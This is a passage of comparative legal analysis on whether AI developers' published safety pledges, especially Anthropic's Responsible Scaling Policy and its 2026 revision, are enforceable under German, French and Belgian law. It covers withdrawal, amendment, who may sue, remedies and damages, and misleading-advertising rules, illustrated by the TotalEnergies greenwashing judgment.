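The widest rule appears in two texts that are not law anywhere. Article 2:107 of the Principles of European Contract Law makes a promise binding if its maker intends it "to be legally binding without acceptance". Article II.-1:103 of the Draft Common Frame of Reference repeats this for unilateral undertakings. Another article of the Draft allows for promises made to the public by advertisement or public notice.

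The parties to a contract can copy the Principles of European Contract Law into it as terms, but under the Rome I Regulation a court will not accept the Principles as the governing law in place of a national law. A claimant therefore cannot rely on Article 2:107 of the Principles as the legal basis for a claim against a developer.

When a national rule can be read in two ways, she can use the article to support one of them. De Saint Moulin cites it to show that the Belgian approach has support beyond Belgium, and a French judge deciding whether Article 1100-1 contains a general rule could reasonably consider it. It would carry little weight in Germany or Italy, where the codes already contain the opposite rule.

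Even under the model rules, a claimant would have to prove that the developer intended to be legally bound, and to be bound without anyone accepting the pledge. The intention to be bound without acceptance is easy to prove for a policy on a website, since the company was not waiting for replies. But proving that the company intended to be legally bound at all is the same obstacle she faces under Belgian law.

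## Whether the developer may change or withdraw the pledge

Anthropic has replaced its policy repeatedly since 2023. A claimant who proves that one of its pledges was binding must therefore also prove that the pledge was still in force on the date relevant to her case. German, French and Belgian law differ on when a promise ends, but in all three a company remains liable for a breach it committed while the promise was in force.

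### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, took effect on 14 May 2025. It set a security standard called ASL-3 to protect model weights against theft by most attackers. If a model required that standard and Anthropic could not yet meet it, the company would not train another model that was at least as capable. It would compare the two during training, and if the new one matched or exceeded the first, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote ties the comparison to "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms.

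Under the same footnote, Anthropic could continue training once it had the security standard in place, even if its safeguards against misuse were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a broader promise, to stop training unless Anthropic could be certain that the AI would be safe. The footnote's narrower wording helps a claimant, because a judge can check whether a company had met a particular security standard but not whether it was certain of safety.

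Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would propose changes to it, and the board had to approve them. Anthropic added, "We will update the public version of the RSP before any changes take effect", and promised to record the differences in a change log.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the pause with a duty to delay development that applies only in certain competitive situations and lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic explained that its earlier policy had committed it to safeguards whatever other developers did. It argued that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. Version 3.0 also changed the amendment clause slightly, so that Anthropic may now publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

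In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no safety incident prompted the decision. A claimant could not use that delay to revive the old promise, because a company does not agree to an obligation to wait merely by choosing to wait.

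### Withdrawal in Germany

Section 658 of the German Civil Code lets a company revoke a promise of reward until somebody has performed the act. Austrian law has the same rule, according to Max-EuP 2012. The company must announce the revocation in the same way as the reward or notify the person concerned directly, so a developer that advertised a bounty on its website cannot end it just by deciding to in a board meeting. If it revokes a bounty of 20,000 euros, a researcher who reported a flaw the day before the announcement still gets the money, but one who reports it the day after gets nothing, even if she has worked on the problem for three months. The company can waive its right to revoke, and courts normally treat a deadline as a waiver, so a bounty "open until 31 December" normally cannot be revoked before then.

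A pledge to hold back a model is not a promise of reward, but the developer could still argue from this rule. If the code lets a company revoke a promise that the code expressly makes binding, a court should hardly hold the company more tightly to a promise that the code does not mention. This argument is convincing as long as nobody has accepted the pledge. Once somebody has, there is a contract, and section 311(1) requires another contract to change it. The developer then needs the other side's agreement, a valid right to amend, or a statutory ground such as a serious change of circumstances.

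Employees have the strongest position. A German employer can withdraw a general promise to its workforce only by agreeing the change with the employees or going through a formal dismissal procedure with an offer of new terms, unless it validly reserved a right to revoke. For pay and benefits, the Federal Labour Court requires such a reservation to state the grounds for revocation.

### Withdrawal in France

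If a French court reads the pledge as an offer, the developer may withdraw it freely until it reaches its addressee. After that, under Article 1116 of the Civil Code, the developer must keep the offer open for the period it has set, or for a reasonable time if it has set none. The sanction for withdrawing early is weak, because the withdrawal still "hinders the conclusion of the contract", as translated in the University of Zurich's *Paper for the 20th of October*, and the developer owes compensation only in tort, which does not cover the benefits expected from the contract.

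Suppose a developer offers to hold back a model for a hospital in Lille and gives the hospital until the end of June to accept. The developer withdraws the offer on 10 June, and the hospital accepts on 12 June. The hospital can recover what it spent on legal advice in reliance on the offer, but it has no contract and cannot claim the delay it was offered. A claimant who can plead a unilateral undertaking should therefore do so.

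Under French case law, an employer that wants to end an undertaking must inform the staff representatives and each employee individually, and give enough notice for negotiations to take place. If it omits a step, the undertaking continues. A developer therefore could not end an undertaking that protects an engineer in Paris from retaliation just by publishing a new policy online, even with a change log.

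A developer cannot write individually to the whole public, so courts would have to adapt these rules for a public pledge. Since contract rules also apply to one-sided acts where they fit, a judge could apply Articles 1210 and 1211. The first forbids perpetual commitments, and the second lets either party end an open-ended contract on reasonable notice. A pledge that "we will not release" a dangerous model has no end date, so the developer could end it on reasonable notice even without having reserved a right to amend it. Publishing the notice where the pledge appeared would be the natural substitute for writing to each employee.

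### Withdrawal in Belgium

Under Belgian law, a company cannot withdraw a unilateral undertaking at will once the addressees or the public have been told of it. Belgian lawyers traditionally explain the binding force of an offer by treating the offer as such an undertaking. A person who accepts an offer within the period for acceptance therefore has a contract even if the offeror has tried to withdraw, whereas in France she would get only limited damages.

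Belgian contract law lets a party end an open-ended commitment on reasonable notice, and Article 5.126 extends the contract rules to one-sided acts. A developer that promises to test every new model can therefore stop after giving reasonable notice. The thalidomide judgment, by contrast, concerned a promise of a single act, which the state could not escape by a later announcement. Similarly, a developer that promises a report by 1 September owes that report even if it later announces that it has changed its mind.

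### What a right to amend does to the promise

A developer will point to its amendment clause as evidence that it never intended a legal duty. This argument has some force when the clause appears alongside words such as "living document". Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it had "always intended" the policy to be a living document, but that statement dates from February 2026 and is poor evidence of what a reader could have understood in 2025. Version 2.2 did call the company's approach "iterative", which is a weaker warning that the policy might change.

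The amendment clause hardly proves that Anthropic did not intend to be bound. Banks and telephone companies reserve the right to change their terms, and their contracts are still binding. Anthropic's promise to publish changes before they took effect also implies that the old text applied until then. If the pledge was otherwise binding, the most natural reading of version 2.2 is that Anthropic could change its future duties by following the stated procedure. Under that reading, the company could not excuse a breach in January by amending the policy in February.

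It is less clear whether the company may change the policy without notice. A developer could argue that anyone who relies on the policy must also accept its amendment clause. A claimant could answer that the clause specifies who decides on changes and where the company publishes them, but not how much time people get to adjust. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. A French or Belgian judge who applied the clause as written would accept a same-day change, but one who found a gap in it could require reasonable notice.

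Consumers have further protection if the pledge is part of a contract. The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a trader alter the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally survives. A court could therefore strike out the amendment clause and leave the pledge in place.

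The same list includes terms that give the trader an exclusive right to interpret the contract. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it defended its safeguards by calling the wording of its own framework ambiguous. Two outside commentators found the wording clear. A court that treated the pledge as binding would interpret it independently and give little weight to any reading the company adopted after the dispute began.

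### A duty that depends on the developer's will

A promise to pause "unless we decide otherwise" would be void under Article 1304-2 of the French Civil Code. Belgian law has a similar ban, which was in Article 1174 of the old code. The reform kept it for conditions that depend purely on the debtor's whim. German law has no equivalent article, and a German judge would more likely conclude that a person who keeps complete freedom has not shown an intention to be bound.

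The developer could argue that this rule makes the pledge void from the start, because its right to amend lets it escape the pledge whenever it likes. There are two good answers. First, lawyers have traditionally applied the rule to conditions that decide whether a duty comes into existence, and have been more willing to accept a right to end an existing one. Second, Anthropic could not escape version 2.2 merely by changing its mind, because it needed its board's approval and had to publish the new text first.

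If a French court still objected to the amendment clause, Article 1184 would let it strike out that clause alone, unless the clause was a decisive element of the commitment. The developer would argue that it was decisive, since no AI company would make an unchangeable promise about a technology that develops so quickly. That argument is plausible, so a claimant would do better to defend the clause as a limited power than to attack it.

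Anthropic's new duty to delay is easier to defend against the ban because it depends on whether Anthropic has a lead, which is a fact about the market. Version 2.2 had a similar exception. If a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would have made that decision itself, but only in response to a competitor.

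Letting a company judge whether its own condition has been met still creates a practical problem. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but his account gives a judge reason to examine how the company reached its conclusion as well as whether it sincerely held it.

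The exception for careless competitors would also weaken a plea of changed circumstances. Article 1195 of the French code and Article 5.74 of the Belgian code may help a debtor whose duty has become excessively burdensome, but only if the change was unforeseeable. What the parties foresaw also matters under Section 313 of the German code. Anthropic had described the danger of a careless competitor in version 2.2. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

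### Three claimants and one change of policy

Suppose that a developer published the same two policies as Anthropic on the same dates and that its pause pledge was legally binding. The other events in this example are invented.

- **14 May 2025:** The policy with the pause pledge takes effect.
- **1 October 2025:** A clinic writes to the developer to accept the pledge, and postpones an upgrade of its computer defences because of it.
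- **10 January 2026:** The developer trains a model that should have triggered a pause, without the required security.
- **24 February 2026:** The new policy replaces the pledge.
- **10 March 2026:** The developer trains another model that the old policy would have stopped.
- **1 April 2026:** A laboratory finds a copy of the old policy, writes to accept it, and postpones its own upgrade.
- **20 June 2026:** Thieves steal the model trained in January and use it to shut down a hospital that has never dealt with the developer.

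The table gives the likely result under each law. A "firm" prediction follows from a settled rule, assuming the pledge was binding, while a "weak" one depends on a point that a court could decide either way.

| Claim | German law | French law | Belgian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, over the January training | Breach (firm) | Breach (firm) | Breach (firm) |
| Clinic, over the March training | Probably no breach (fairly firm) | Depends on whether notice was necessary (weak) | Depends on whether notice was necessary (weak) |
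| Laboratory | No claim (firm) | No claim (firm) | No claim (firm) |
| Hospital, over the January training | No claim on the promise (firm) | Possible claim (weak) | Possible claim, somewhat stronger (weak) |

The clinic's claim over the January training is the simplest, since the pledge was in force and the clinic had accepted it. For the March training, a German court would probably apply the amendment clause as part of the contract. It would also check whether the change was reasonable for the clinic, as German law requires when a party reserves the right to change what it promised. The change should pass that test, because the clinic paid nothing for the pledge. In France or Belgium, the clinic could argue that two weeks' notice was too short for a customer that had to reorganise its computer defences. That argument would be very weak if the developer had trained the second model in December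 instead of March.

The laboratory tried to accept the offer too late, because the developer had publicly replaced it five weeks earlier and any reasonable time for keeping a 2025 offer open had run out. The laboratory also cannot plausibly claim it was misled if the developer, like Anthropic, lists old versions of its policy with their effective dates. The result could be different if a salesperson had sent the laboratory the old policy in April and presented it as current, because the laboratory could then rely on that message.

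The hospital has accepted nothing, so under German law it has no contract to enforce. In France and Belgium, its best argument is that the breach happened in January, before the pledge ended, although the harm came in June. Its case is stronger in Belgium, where unilateral undertakings are better established, but it would still have to show that it was among those entitled to enforce this one.

The hospital should base its claim on the training in January, not on the poor security at the time of the theft. Version 2.2 restricted both the training and the storage of dangerous models, and Anthropic promised to delete model weights if it could not otherwise protect them adequately. But by June the new policy had replaced those promises with an overview of planned safeguards. The developer would reply that it could have trained the same model after 24 February without breaking any promise, and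 that the thieves would then have stolen it anyway. That defence depends on how long the training would have taken. If the developer could not have finished the model by 20 June, the hospital can still argue that a pause in January would have prevented the attack.

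## Who may sue, and what a court can order

A hospital that loses its patient records after a developer breaks a safety pledge had an interest in the pledge, but it can sue on the pledge only if the developer owed it something. Most of the people a safety pledge protects are not addressees, the people to whom the developer made the promise. They are only beneficiaries, people who would be helped if the developer kept it, and that is normally not enough to let them sue.

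### Why a promise to everyone may give nobody a right

An obligation ties a debtor to a creditor, who can demand performance. Denoncin treats the addressee of a promise in a company code as its creditor, whether or not the addressee benefits from it. He counts the general public among the addressees, particularly customers, staff, investors and the campaign groups whose criticism the company hopes to deflect. But he thinks claimants with looser links to the company will find it harder to show that they are creditors.

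That caution suits safety pledges, because a company can want everyone to read a promise without wanting to owe it to each reader. If every reader had a right to stop a model, the company could settle with one and face the same claim from the next. It could also never be released from the promise, because everyone would have to agree. A judge who considers these consequences will hesitate to find that the company intended them.

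A bounty avoids the problem because only the researcher who reports a flaw can claim the money. A developer's promise to hold back a model has no similarly identifiable creditor. The developer could provide one by naming a group, such as "every hospital that registers with us".

### Five possible claimants

A paying user can sue if the pledge is part of her contract. She can demand performance without having suffered harm, and Belgian law may also let her withhold payment, pay a lower price or end the contract. But because she has little at stake, a court will hesitate to shut down a model that millions of others use, though it will readily let her cancel a 20-euro subscription if the developer skipped a promised test.

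A business customer can bring the same claim and usually has more to lose. It may also be able to negotiate a better promise, such as a clause requiring the developer to deliver a test report before releasing each new version. However, business contracts often cap the supplier's liability, and courts uphold such caps more readily against businesses than against consumers.

An injured bystander has no contract of her own, but German, French and Belgian law allow the two parties to a contract to give a third person a right under it. In Belgium, as Denoncin explains, the parties must be able to determine who that person is from the start, and she must exist and be identifiable by the time performance is due. Both parties must clearly have intended to give her a right, and any doubt counts against her. If a developer promises a software company to test each version "for the protection of the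 hospitals that use your product", a hospital that uses the product has a good claim, its patients have a weaker one, and a hospital with different software has none. The bystander may also never learn that the contract exists.

A competitor will seldom be the addressee of a pledge. Nelson could enforce Camaieu's promise because the two companies had signed a settlement. The text of the Seoul commitments does not describe a bargain between the signatories. A signatory might still argue that the companies promised restraint to each other, since each can hold back more easily if the others do, and this plausibly explains why they signed together. A competitor that loses customers to a developer with a false pledge would do better to rely on unfair competition law.

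An association, like anyone else, can enforce a promise that a developer made to it. If the promise was made to other people, the association needs a rule that allows it to sue. That rule does not make the pledge enforceable, so someone must still have a right that the association can assert.

### When associations may sue in Germany, France and Belgium

In Germany, qualified consumer associations listed under section 4 of the Injunctions Act can seek an injunction against unlawful contract terms and breaches of consumer-protection statutes, but a broken promise is not by itself either of these. The claimant in OLG Koblenz (2025), a judgment of the Koblenz Higher Regional Court, was on that list. It is the umbrella body for all 16 German consumer centres and more than 25 other consumer associations.

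The Consumer Rights Enforcement Act is more useful for enforcing a promise. Under section 1, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 13*, associations can sue over the "claims and legal relationships" of many consumers against a business, and this wording isn't limited to particular statutes. The Act also treats a firm as a consumer if it has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 2 million euros, so a small software company could benefit.

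The association can ask the court to order performance to the consumers or to decide a common question. Hannich explains that actions for an injunction or a declaration mainly serve interests beyond those of individuals, while actions for performance mainly serve compensation. For a safety pledge, the Act may be most useful for asking the court whether the pledge is part of every subscriber's contract. The association must show that the answer could affect at least 50 consumers. A declaration would save each subscriber from arguing the point again, though it would not stop a model.

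In France, a law of 30 April 2025 created a single group action for people in a similar situation who suffer damage because a business breached its legal or contractual obligations. Approved associations can seek compensation or an order to stop the breach. Some other associations with at least two years of activity can seek only the order. A court could reasonably extend the action to unilateral undertakings, which are not literally contractual obligations, because the French civil code applies contract rules to unilateral acts. French courts have also let associations sue in their own name to defend the collective interests described in their statutes.

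In Belgium, Article 17 of the Judicial Code allows certain associations to sue to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms. A patients' rights association could argue that a pledge not to release a model capable of attacking hospitals protects the right to life. The association would still have to show that the developer owed a duty under the pledge. Denoncin notes that a campaign group has no claim if a code binds the company only through a contract the group is not party to.

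In 2016 Belgium's Constitutional Court held that judges may not automatically limit an environmental association to one symbolic euro for non-material harm to its cause. When setting the amount, they can consider the association's aims, activities and efforts, and the seriousness of the harm. The ruling concerned liability for wrongful conduct, so it does not establish that an association can enforce someone's promise.

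### What the Representative Actions Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, known as the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to let designated bodies sue on behalf of consumers. It covers only breaches of the EU laws listed in its first annex that harm, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Consumer protection*, mentions fields such as health, telecommunications and data protection. The annex begins with product liability and unfair contract terms, and has included the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

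A claim based only on a unilateral undertaking falls outside the Directive, because the duty comes from the promise and the national law that enforces it. The same pledge can still lead to a claim within the Directive if the developer broke a listed law, for example by misleading consumers about its tests. Member states may keep or create wider procedures, as Germany has done.

Where the Directive applies, it makes seeking an injunction much easier. The association does not need a request from individual consumers, or proof that they suffered loss or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. If the association seeks compensation, consumers must be able to choose whether to take part, and those who live in another member state must expressly opt in.

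A designated body can also sue in other member states, but only if it is a non-profit organisation, is independent of businesses with an interest in the case, and has worked publicly to protect consumers for at least twelve months. An institute that studies catastrophic AI risk would not qualify on its expertise alone, because its statutes would also have to show a legitimate interest in protecting consumers.

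### The remedies compared

A court can order performance in kind, which means the company must do what it promised. If the company disobeys, the court can impose a penalty payment to pressure it to comply, separate from any compensation. The court can also make an urgent interim order that applies until it has decided the dispute, and it can award damages to compensate for loss.

| Remedy | Germany | France | Belgium |
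|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in kind | Normally available, unless impossible or grossly disproportionate | Available unless impossible or, for a debtor in good faith, manifestly disproportionate in cost | Available unless impossible or an abuse of right |
| Penalty for disobedience | Up to €25,000 at a time for a failure to act, or €250,000 for each breach of a ban, payable to the state | An amount set by the court, often per day, payable to the claimant | As in France, but only at the claimant's request |
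| Urgent interim order | Requires credible evidence of the right and the urgency | Performance only if the duty is not seriously disputable, but protection against imminent harm even in a dispute | Requires urgency and an apparent right |
| Damages | Compensation for proven loss, unless the company shows it was not at fault | Compensation for direct and foreseeable loss, with wider liability for deliberate or gross fault | Compensation that puts the claimant where performance would have put her |

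Penalties in France and Belgium can be large enough to affect a major developer, while a German penalty of 25,000 euros could be less than the developer would lose from a one-hour delay. Before a claimant can collect a penalty abroad, such as a French penalty from an Irish subsidiary, Article 55 of the Brussels Ia Regulation requires the court that imposed it to fix the final amount.

An interim order to stop a launch would be hard to obtain. The developer would argue that no settled case law makes its pledge binding, which in France may be enough to make the duty seriously disputable. In Germany, a claimant who obtains an order that was unjustified from the start must compensate the developer for the resulting loss, even if she acted in good faith. Few associations could afford to compensate a developer for a month's delay to a popular model. A request to preserve evidence is more realistic.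 Under Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, a claimant with a legitimate reason can ask a judge to order investigative measures before a trial, which could secure the developer's test records.

A claimant who wins at trial may face further expense. In the Koblenz case, the claimant could enforce the judgment before it became final only by providing security of 110 per cent of the amount it wanted to enforce.

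### Could a court order a test, a report or a halt?

A court needs a promise precise enough that the company knows what to do and a judge can later check whether it was done. An order to "comply with your safety policy" would be too vague for either purpose. A workable order might require the company to test model A within 60 days, using the cyberattack tests described in section 3 of its policy of 1 March, and to publish the results. If the policy doesn't identify any tests, the judge would have to design the safety programme, which is outside a judge's role.

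Publishing a report is the easiest of the three to order, because the judge can check the website on the due date and publication costs the company little. But if the policy promises a report "every six months" without listing the required contents, the company could comply with a very thin one. A court could let the company remove details that would help attackers, if the promise allows this.

A promise to test a model is harder to enforce than a promise to repair a roof, because outsiders may not be able to run the test properly. If a builder fails to repair the roof, the customer can hire another and bill the first. An outside laboratory can test a model through its public interface, but it may need the developer's help to switch off safeguards or examine an unreleased version. The court would then have to rely on penalties to make the developer cooperate. It can order the test and specify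 the method, but it cannot order a favourable result.

A court could order a developer to withdraw a model if the developer had promised not to deploy it until it passed a named test, and then deployed it without running the test. The order should identify the model, the services affected and the event that ends the order. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, it cannot recall them, and in that case an order could only stop further distribution.

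The harm to other users would also matter. Denoncin discusses a similar problem with the chemical company Solvay's promise to move its energy use towards renewable sources. If an environmental association tried to enforce the promise, a Belgian court might find this an abuse of right because the cost to Solvay would be out of all proportion to the association's own benefit. But Denoncin, relying on a 2021 judgment of the Court of Cassation, argues that the court may also count the public interest the association defends. For a dangerous AI model, that interest could justify a halt. The public interest may also weigh against a halt if hospitals already depend on the model, so a judge might allow them time to switch.

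In the thalidomide case, which de Saint Moulin discusses, the Brussels court ordered the state to present a bill but left the decision to parliament. A judge could similarly order a developer to hold a promised safety review without dictating its outcome. Even a full victory may be temporary, since a company bound by an open-ended promise can still end it with reasonable notice.

### What a business could recover

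Suppose a business pays 200,000 euros to move its systems to a new model because the developer promised to test the model for security flaws before release. The developer skips the tests. When the business finds out, it pays an outside firm 80,000 euros for an audit. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the developer owed the promise to the business and that no contract term limits the claim.

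Damages are usually meant to put the business where it would have been if the developer had run the tests. The business would still have paid the 200,000 euros to move, so it cannot recover that sum merely because the developer broke its promise. It would not, however, have needed the audit.

| What the audit finds | Moving costs recoverable | Audit costs recoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious flaw, and the business keeps the model | €0 | €80,000 | €80,000 |
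| A flaw that the promised tests would have found, and the business must leave at once | €200,000 | €80,000 | €280,000 |
| The same flaw, after one of four planned years of use | €150,000 | €80,000 | €230,000 |
| A flaw that the promised tests would have missed, and the business must leave | €0 | €80,000 | €80,000 |

To recover its moving costs, the business must prove that the promised tests would have found the flaw and that the developer would then have withheld the model, so that the business would never have moved to it. If the developer would have repaired the flaw instead, the business can still argue that it would have had a usable model for its money. In Germany, a claim for wasted expenditure under section 284 of the Civil Code also requires the business to have spent the money in reliance on the promised performance. An email from the time in which a manager gave the testing pledge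 as the reason for choosing the model would be good evidence of that reliance.

The audit claim is simpler but also has limits. If the business's insurer required an audit anyway, the developer's breach did not cause the cost. If 30,000 euros of the bill paid for checking the business's own software, the business can recover only the remaining 50,000. Before hiring the auditor, the business should normally give the developer a deadline to run the missing tests. Otherwise the developer may argue that it would have run them itself.

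A general rise in risk is different because nobody has yet suffered a loss that a court can measure. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a yearly risk of one in 1,000 of losing 5 million euros in a cyberattack, and the skipped tests double that risk. An economist could put the extra expected yearly loss at 5,000 euros per hospital, or 5 million euros in total. But no hospital has lost 5,000 euros. Most will lose nothing, and the few that are attacked will lose 5 million euros each.

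If an attack does occur, a hospital with a right under the pledge has a loss to claim, but on these figures there is an even chance that the attack would have happened anyway. A German court would normally reject the claim because causation is unproven. French and Belgian courts can award compensation for a lost chance of avoiding harm, and might award about half the loss. French courts have also compensated workers for anxiety about their high risk of disease after exposure to asbestos, but compensating everyone who worries about a powerful AI model would greatly extend those rulings.

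### Would enforcement lead companies to promise less?

If judges enforced safety policies, developers might weaken their wording, publish nothing or stop admitting their mistakes. Developers with the most detailed policies would face the most claims, while a competitor that had promised nothing would be safe from them.

Kawakami's warning about "crowding out" rests on a psychological argument. A company that follows its code because it believes in it may come to treat the code as a matter of cost if the law also threatens it, and eventually follow it less. Denoncin illustrates this with a 1998 experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents rose significantly. One explanation is that parents had felt a duty to be punctual, but the fines made them feel they were paying for extra time.

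Denoncin replies that research on this effect does not show that legal sanctions generally weaken people's motives, and that a legal rule can also persuade people that a matter is important. Denoncin's second reply is that companies often adopt codes to attract customers and investors or to discourage regulation, so they may have less conviction to lose. This is plausible for many corporate codes but less certain for AI developers, some of whose staff plainly care about catastrophic risk. The day-care experiment is also weak evidence about AI developers, since parents paying a small fine are not much like a company facing a court order.

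Denoncin reports that some companies sued over their codes later expanded them, while others deleted the disputed provisions. He does not think one can predict which response will prevail. A company can also keep its code and disclaim its legal effect, as the Belgian materials company Umicore does by stating that its code creates no rights for customers, competitors or anybody else. AI developers will probably do the same, because a disclaimer takes only one sentence and preserves most of a pledge's publicity value.

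Some of the promises that enforcement would drive out may have little value. Denoncin argues that if companies stop making promises they never took seriously, investors and customers can adjust their expectations and governments can decide whether to legislate. This argument is strongest for pledges that mislead people. It does not resolve the concern about a developer that intends to keep its promise but fears an unpredictable judgment.

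Leyens writes that uncertainty about legal consequences can itself make companies too cautious and hamper self-regulation. If so, courts could reduce that caution by making clear which promises bind. A developer could then make a firm promise to a named hospital without fearing claims from every reader of its website.

Developers also weaken their pledges without pressure from the courts. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, citing competitors rather than lawsuits. Competition may therefore influence how much developers promise more than litigation does. If so, refusing to enforce pledges would do little to preserve the strongest ones, although it might still encourage companies to be candid about how well they keep them.

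## Other legal routes when the promise itself does not bind

A pledge that creates no obligation can still have legal consequences for the company that published it. It may have misled consumers, become part of what a customer bought, or shown how careful the company should have been. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties that overlap with many pledges. Of these four routes, only a customer's contract can require the company to do what it promised. The others let a court or regulator stop a false statement, order compensation for an injury, or enforce a duty the company would owe even without the pledge.

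### Breaking a commitment in a code of conduct

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Directive 2005/29) forbids traders to mislead consumers. Article 6(2)(b) covers a trader that breaks a commitment in a code of conduct by which it has undertaken to be bound. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the trader must have indicated in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that it is bound by the code. The practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made.

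Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is firm and verifiable, unlike the goals in its Roadmap. But a developer that calls its policy a "voluntary framework" has hardly told consumers that the policy binds it, so even this promise would probably fail the test.

It is also doubtful whether one company's own policy is a "code". Article 2(f) defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, which defines the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound by it. A claimant can argue that a "set of rules" needs no agreement between companies, and that under Article 2(g) a single trader can be responsible for a code. The developer can reply that the definition refers to "traders" who undertake to be bound, and that a single trader can be responsible for a code that others follow, as when a manufacturer writes one for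 its dealers. The developer's reading seems to fit the text better, since a company that can rewrite its rules whenever it likes has not undertaken to be bound by them, but a court could decide otherwise.

A text that several companies have joined fits the definition more easily. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better example than the Seoul commitments, whose wording makes it hard to say that the signatories undertook to be bound. If a developer told consumers that it follows the EU code and then broke a firm commitment in it, Article 6(2)(b) could apply. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is an unfair practice in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove that the claim affected a purchase.

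Article 6(1)(c) makes the dispute about codes less important because it covers misleading statements about "the extent of the trader's commitments", wherever the trader made them. Under this provision, the claimant must show that the statement gave consumers a false impression, whereas under the rule on codes it is enough that the company broke its commitment. Suppose a developer sincerely promises in January to test every model and skips a test in June. It did not mislead the people who subscribed in January, but if the promise is still on its sales page in July, it is misleading the people who subscribe then.

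### The judgment against TotalEnergies

On 23 October 2025, the Paris court of first instance (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2025) applied the general rule to a company's promises about the future. Three environmental associations had sued the oil and gas company TotalEnergies and the subsidiary that runs its French retail website over a campaign that began in 2021, when the company changed its name from Total. In the campaign, the company spoke of its "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and to become a major player in the energy transition. The associations also objected to its statements about natural gas and biofuels.

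The judges went through 44 communications one by one.

| Communications | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On climate strategy, without the disputed wording | 18 | Not examined further |
| On climate strategy, as company news (a manifesto, social media posts, extracts from climate reports) | 9 | Outside the rules, because they had no direct connection with selling anything |
| On climate strategy, on the French retail website | 3 | Misleading |
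| On natural gas | 10 | Claim rejected |
| On biofuels | 4 | Claim rejected |

The three retail pages differed from the others in purpose. One appeared under "five good reasons to choose us" and invited readers to subscribe by telephone. The court accepted that a message on the parent company's site, which sells nothing, could in principle fall under the directive. But it found that the messages there informed people about the group's new name and strategy and did not promote a product.

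TotalEnergies argued that an "ambition" is only a wish. The judges replied that to a consumer the word meant the same as "commitment", because the company said it had already begun to change. TotalEnergies had also used "carbon neutrality" in a way that would remind consumers of the Paris Agreement and the science behind it, which calls for rapid cuts in fossil fuel use. It had not told them that it was following its own scenario, in which it would keep investing in oil and gas. The court declined to judge whether that scenario was sound. It faulted the company for letting customers believe that buying its energy supported the scientists' recommendations.

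The company also produced a survey showing that price decides which energy supplier people choose. The court answered that consumers still look at price but increasingly consider environmental qualities. The court was fairly generous in finding an effect on purchases on this basis, and a claimant suing over AI safety could not count on the same treatment without evidence that subscribers care about safety.

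The court gave the companies one month to remove the only text still online, after which they would owe 10,000 euros for each day of delay, for up to 180 days. They also had to display a link to the ruling on the retail site's home page for 180 days, pay each association 8,000 euros in damages and pay 15,000 euros towards the associations' costs. The court rejected the associations' request that it order warnings in future advertising.

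TotalEnergies decided not to appeal, according to AFP's *TotalEnergies declines to appeal ruling on 'misleading' climate claims* (2025). TotalEnergies (2025) fairly stressed that the court had dismissed most of the claims and that the order concerned three paragraphs on one website. But the ruling was also the first to hold a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy, as Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) notes. An adviser should check whether the associations appealed against the parts they lost.

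### What the judgment means for a safety pledge

Where a developer publishes its pledge may matter more than the wording. A safety policy in the research section of a website resembles TotalEnergies' manifesto, and a French court could treat it as company news. The same pledge on a page comparing subscription prices would be advertising. A claimant should therefore look for places where the sales department has repeated the pledge, even in a weaker form.

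Aspirational wording may be enough to support a claim of misleading practices. Words like "we aim to" usually count against a claimant who argues that a company made a binding promise. But the Paris judges, applying the general rule on misleading practices, asked what an ordinary customer would understand and treated an ambition as a commitment. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that advertises its "ambition never to release a dangerous model".

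The claimant would have more trouble showing that the advertisement was misleading. The Paris court could compare TotalEnergies' plans with a scientific meaning of carbon neutrality that the company had invoked, but "safe AI" has no comparable definition. The easiest cases will involve plain facts, for instance if a developer advertises "independent testing" that its own staff carried out. An omission could also be enough, for example if a sales page promises that the developer will pause if a model becomes too dangerous, but doesn't mention that the policy allows it to continue whenever a competitor is close behind. A court could well find the missing exception material, because a subscriber who reads only the sales page gets a much stronger assurance than the company has given.

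EU law is now stricter about environmental promises. Under Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, a trader that advertises its future environmental performance must make clear, public and verifiable commitments, set them out in a detailed and realistic plan, and have an independent expert check the plan regularly. No such rule exists for AI safety promises, and a judge could hardly invent one, because the legislature limited the rule to environmental claims.

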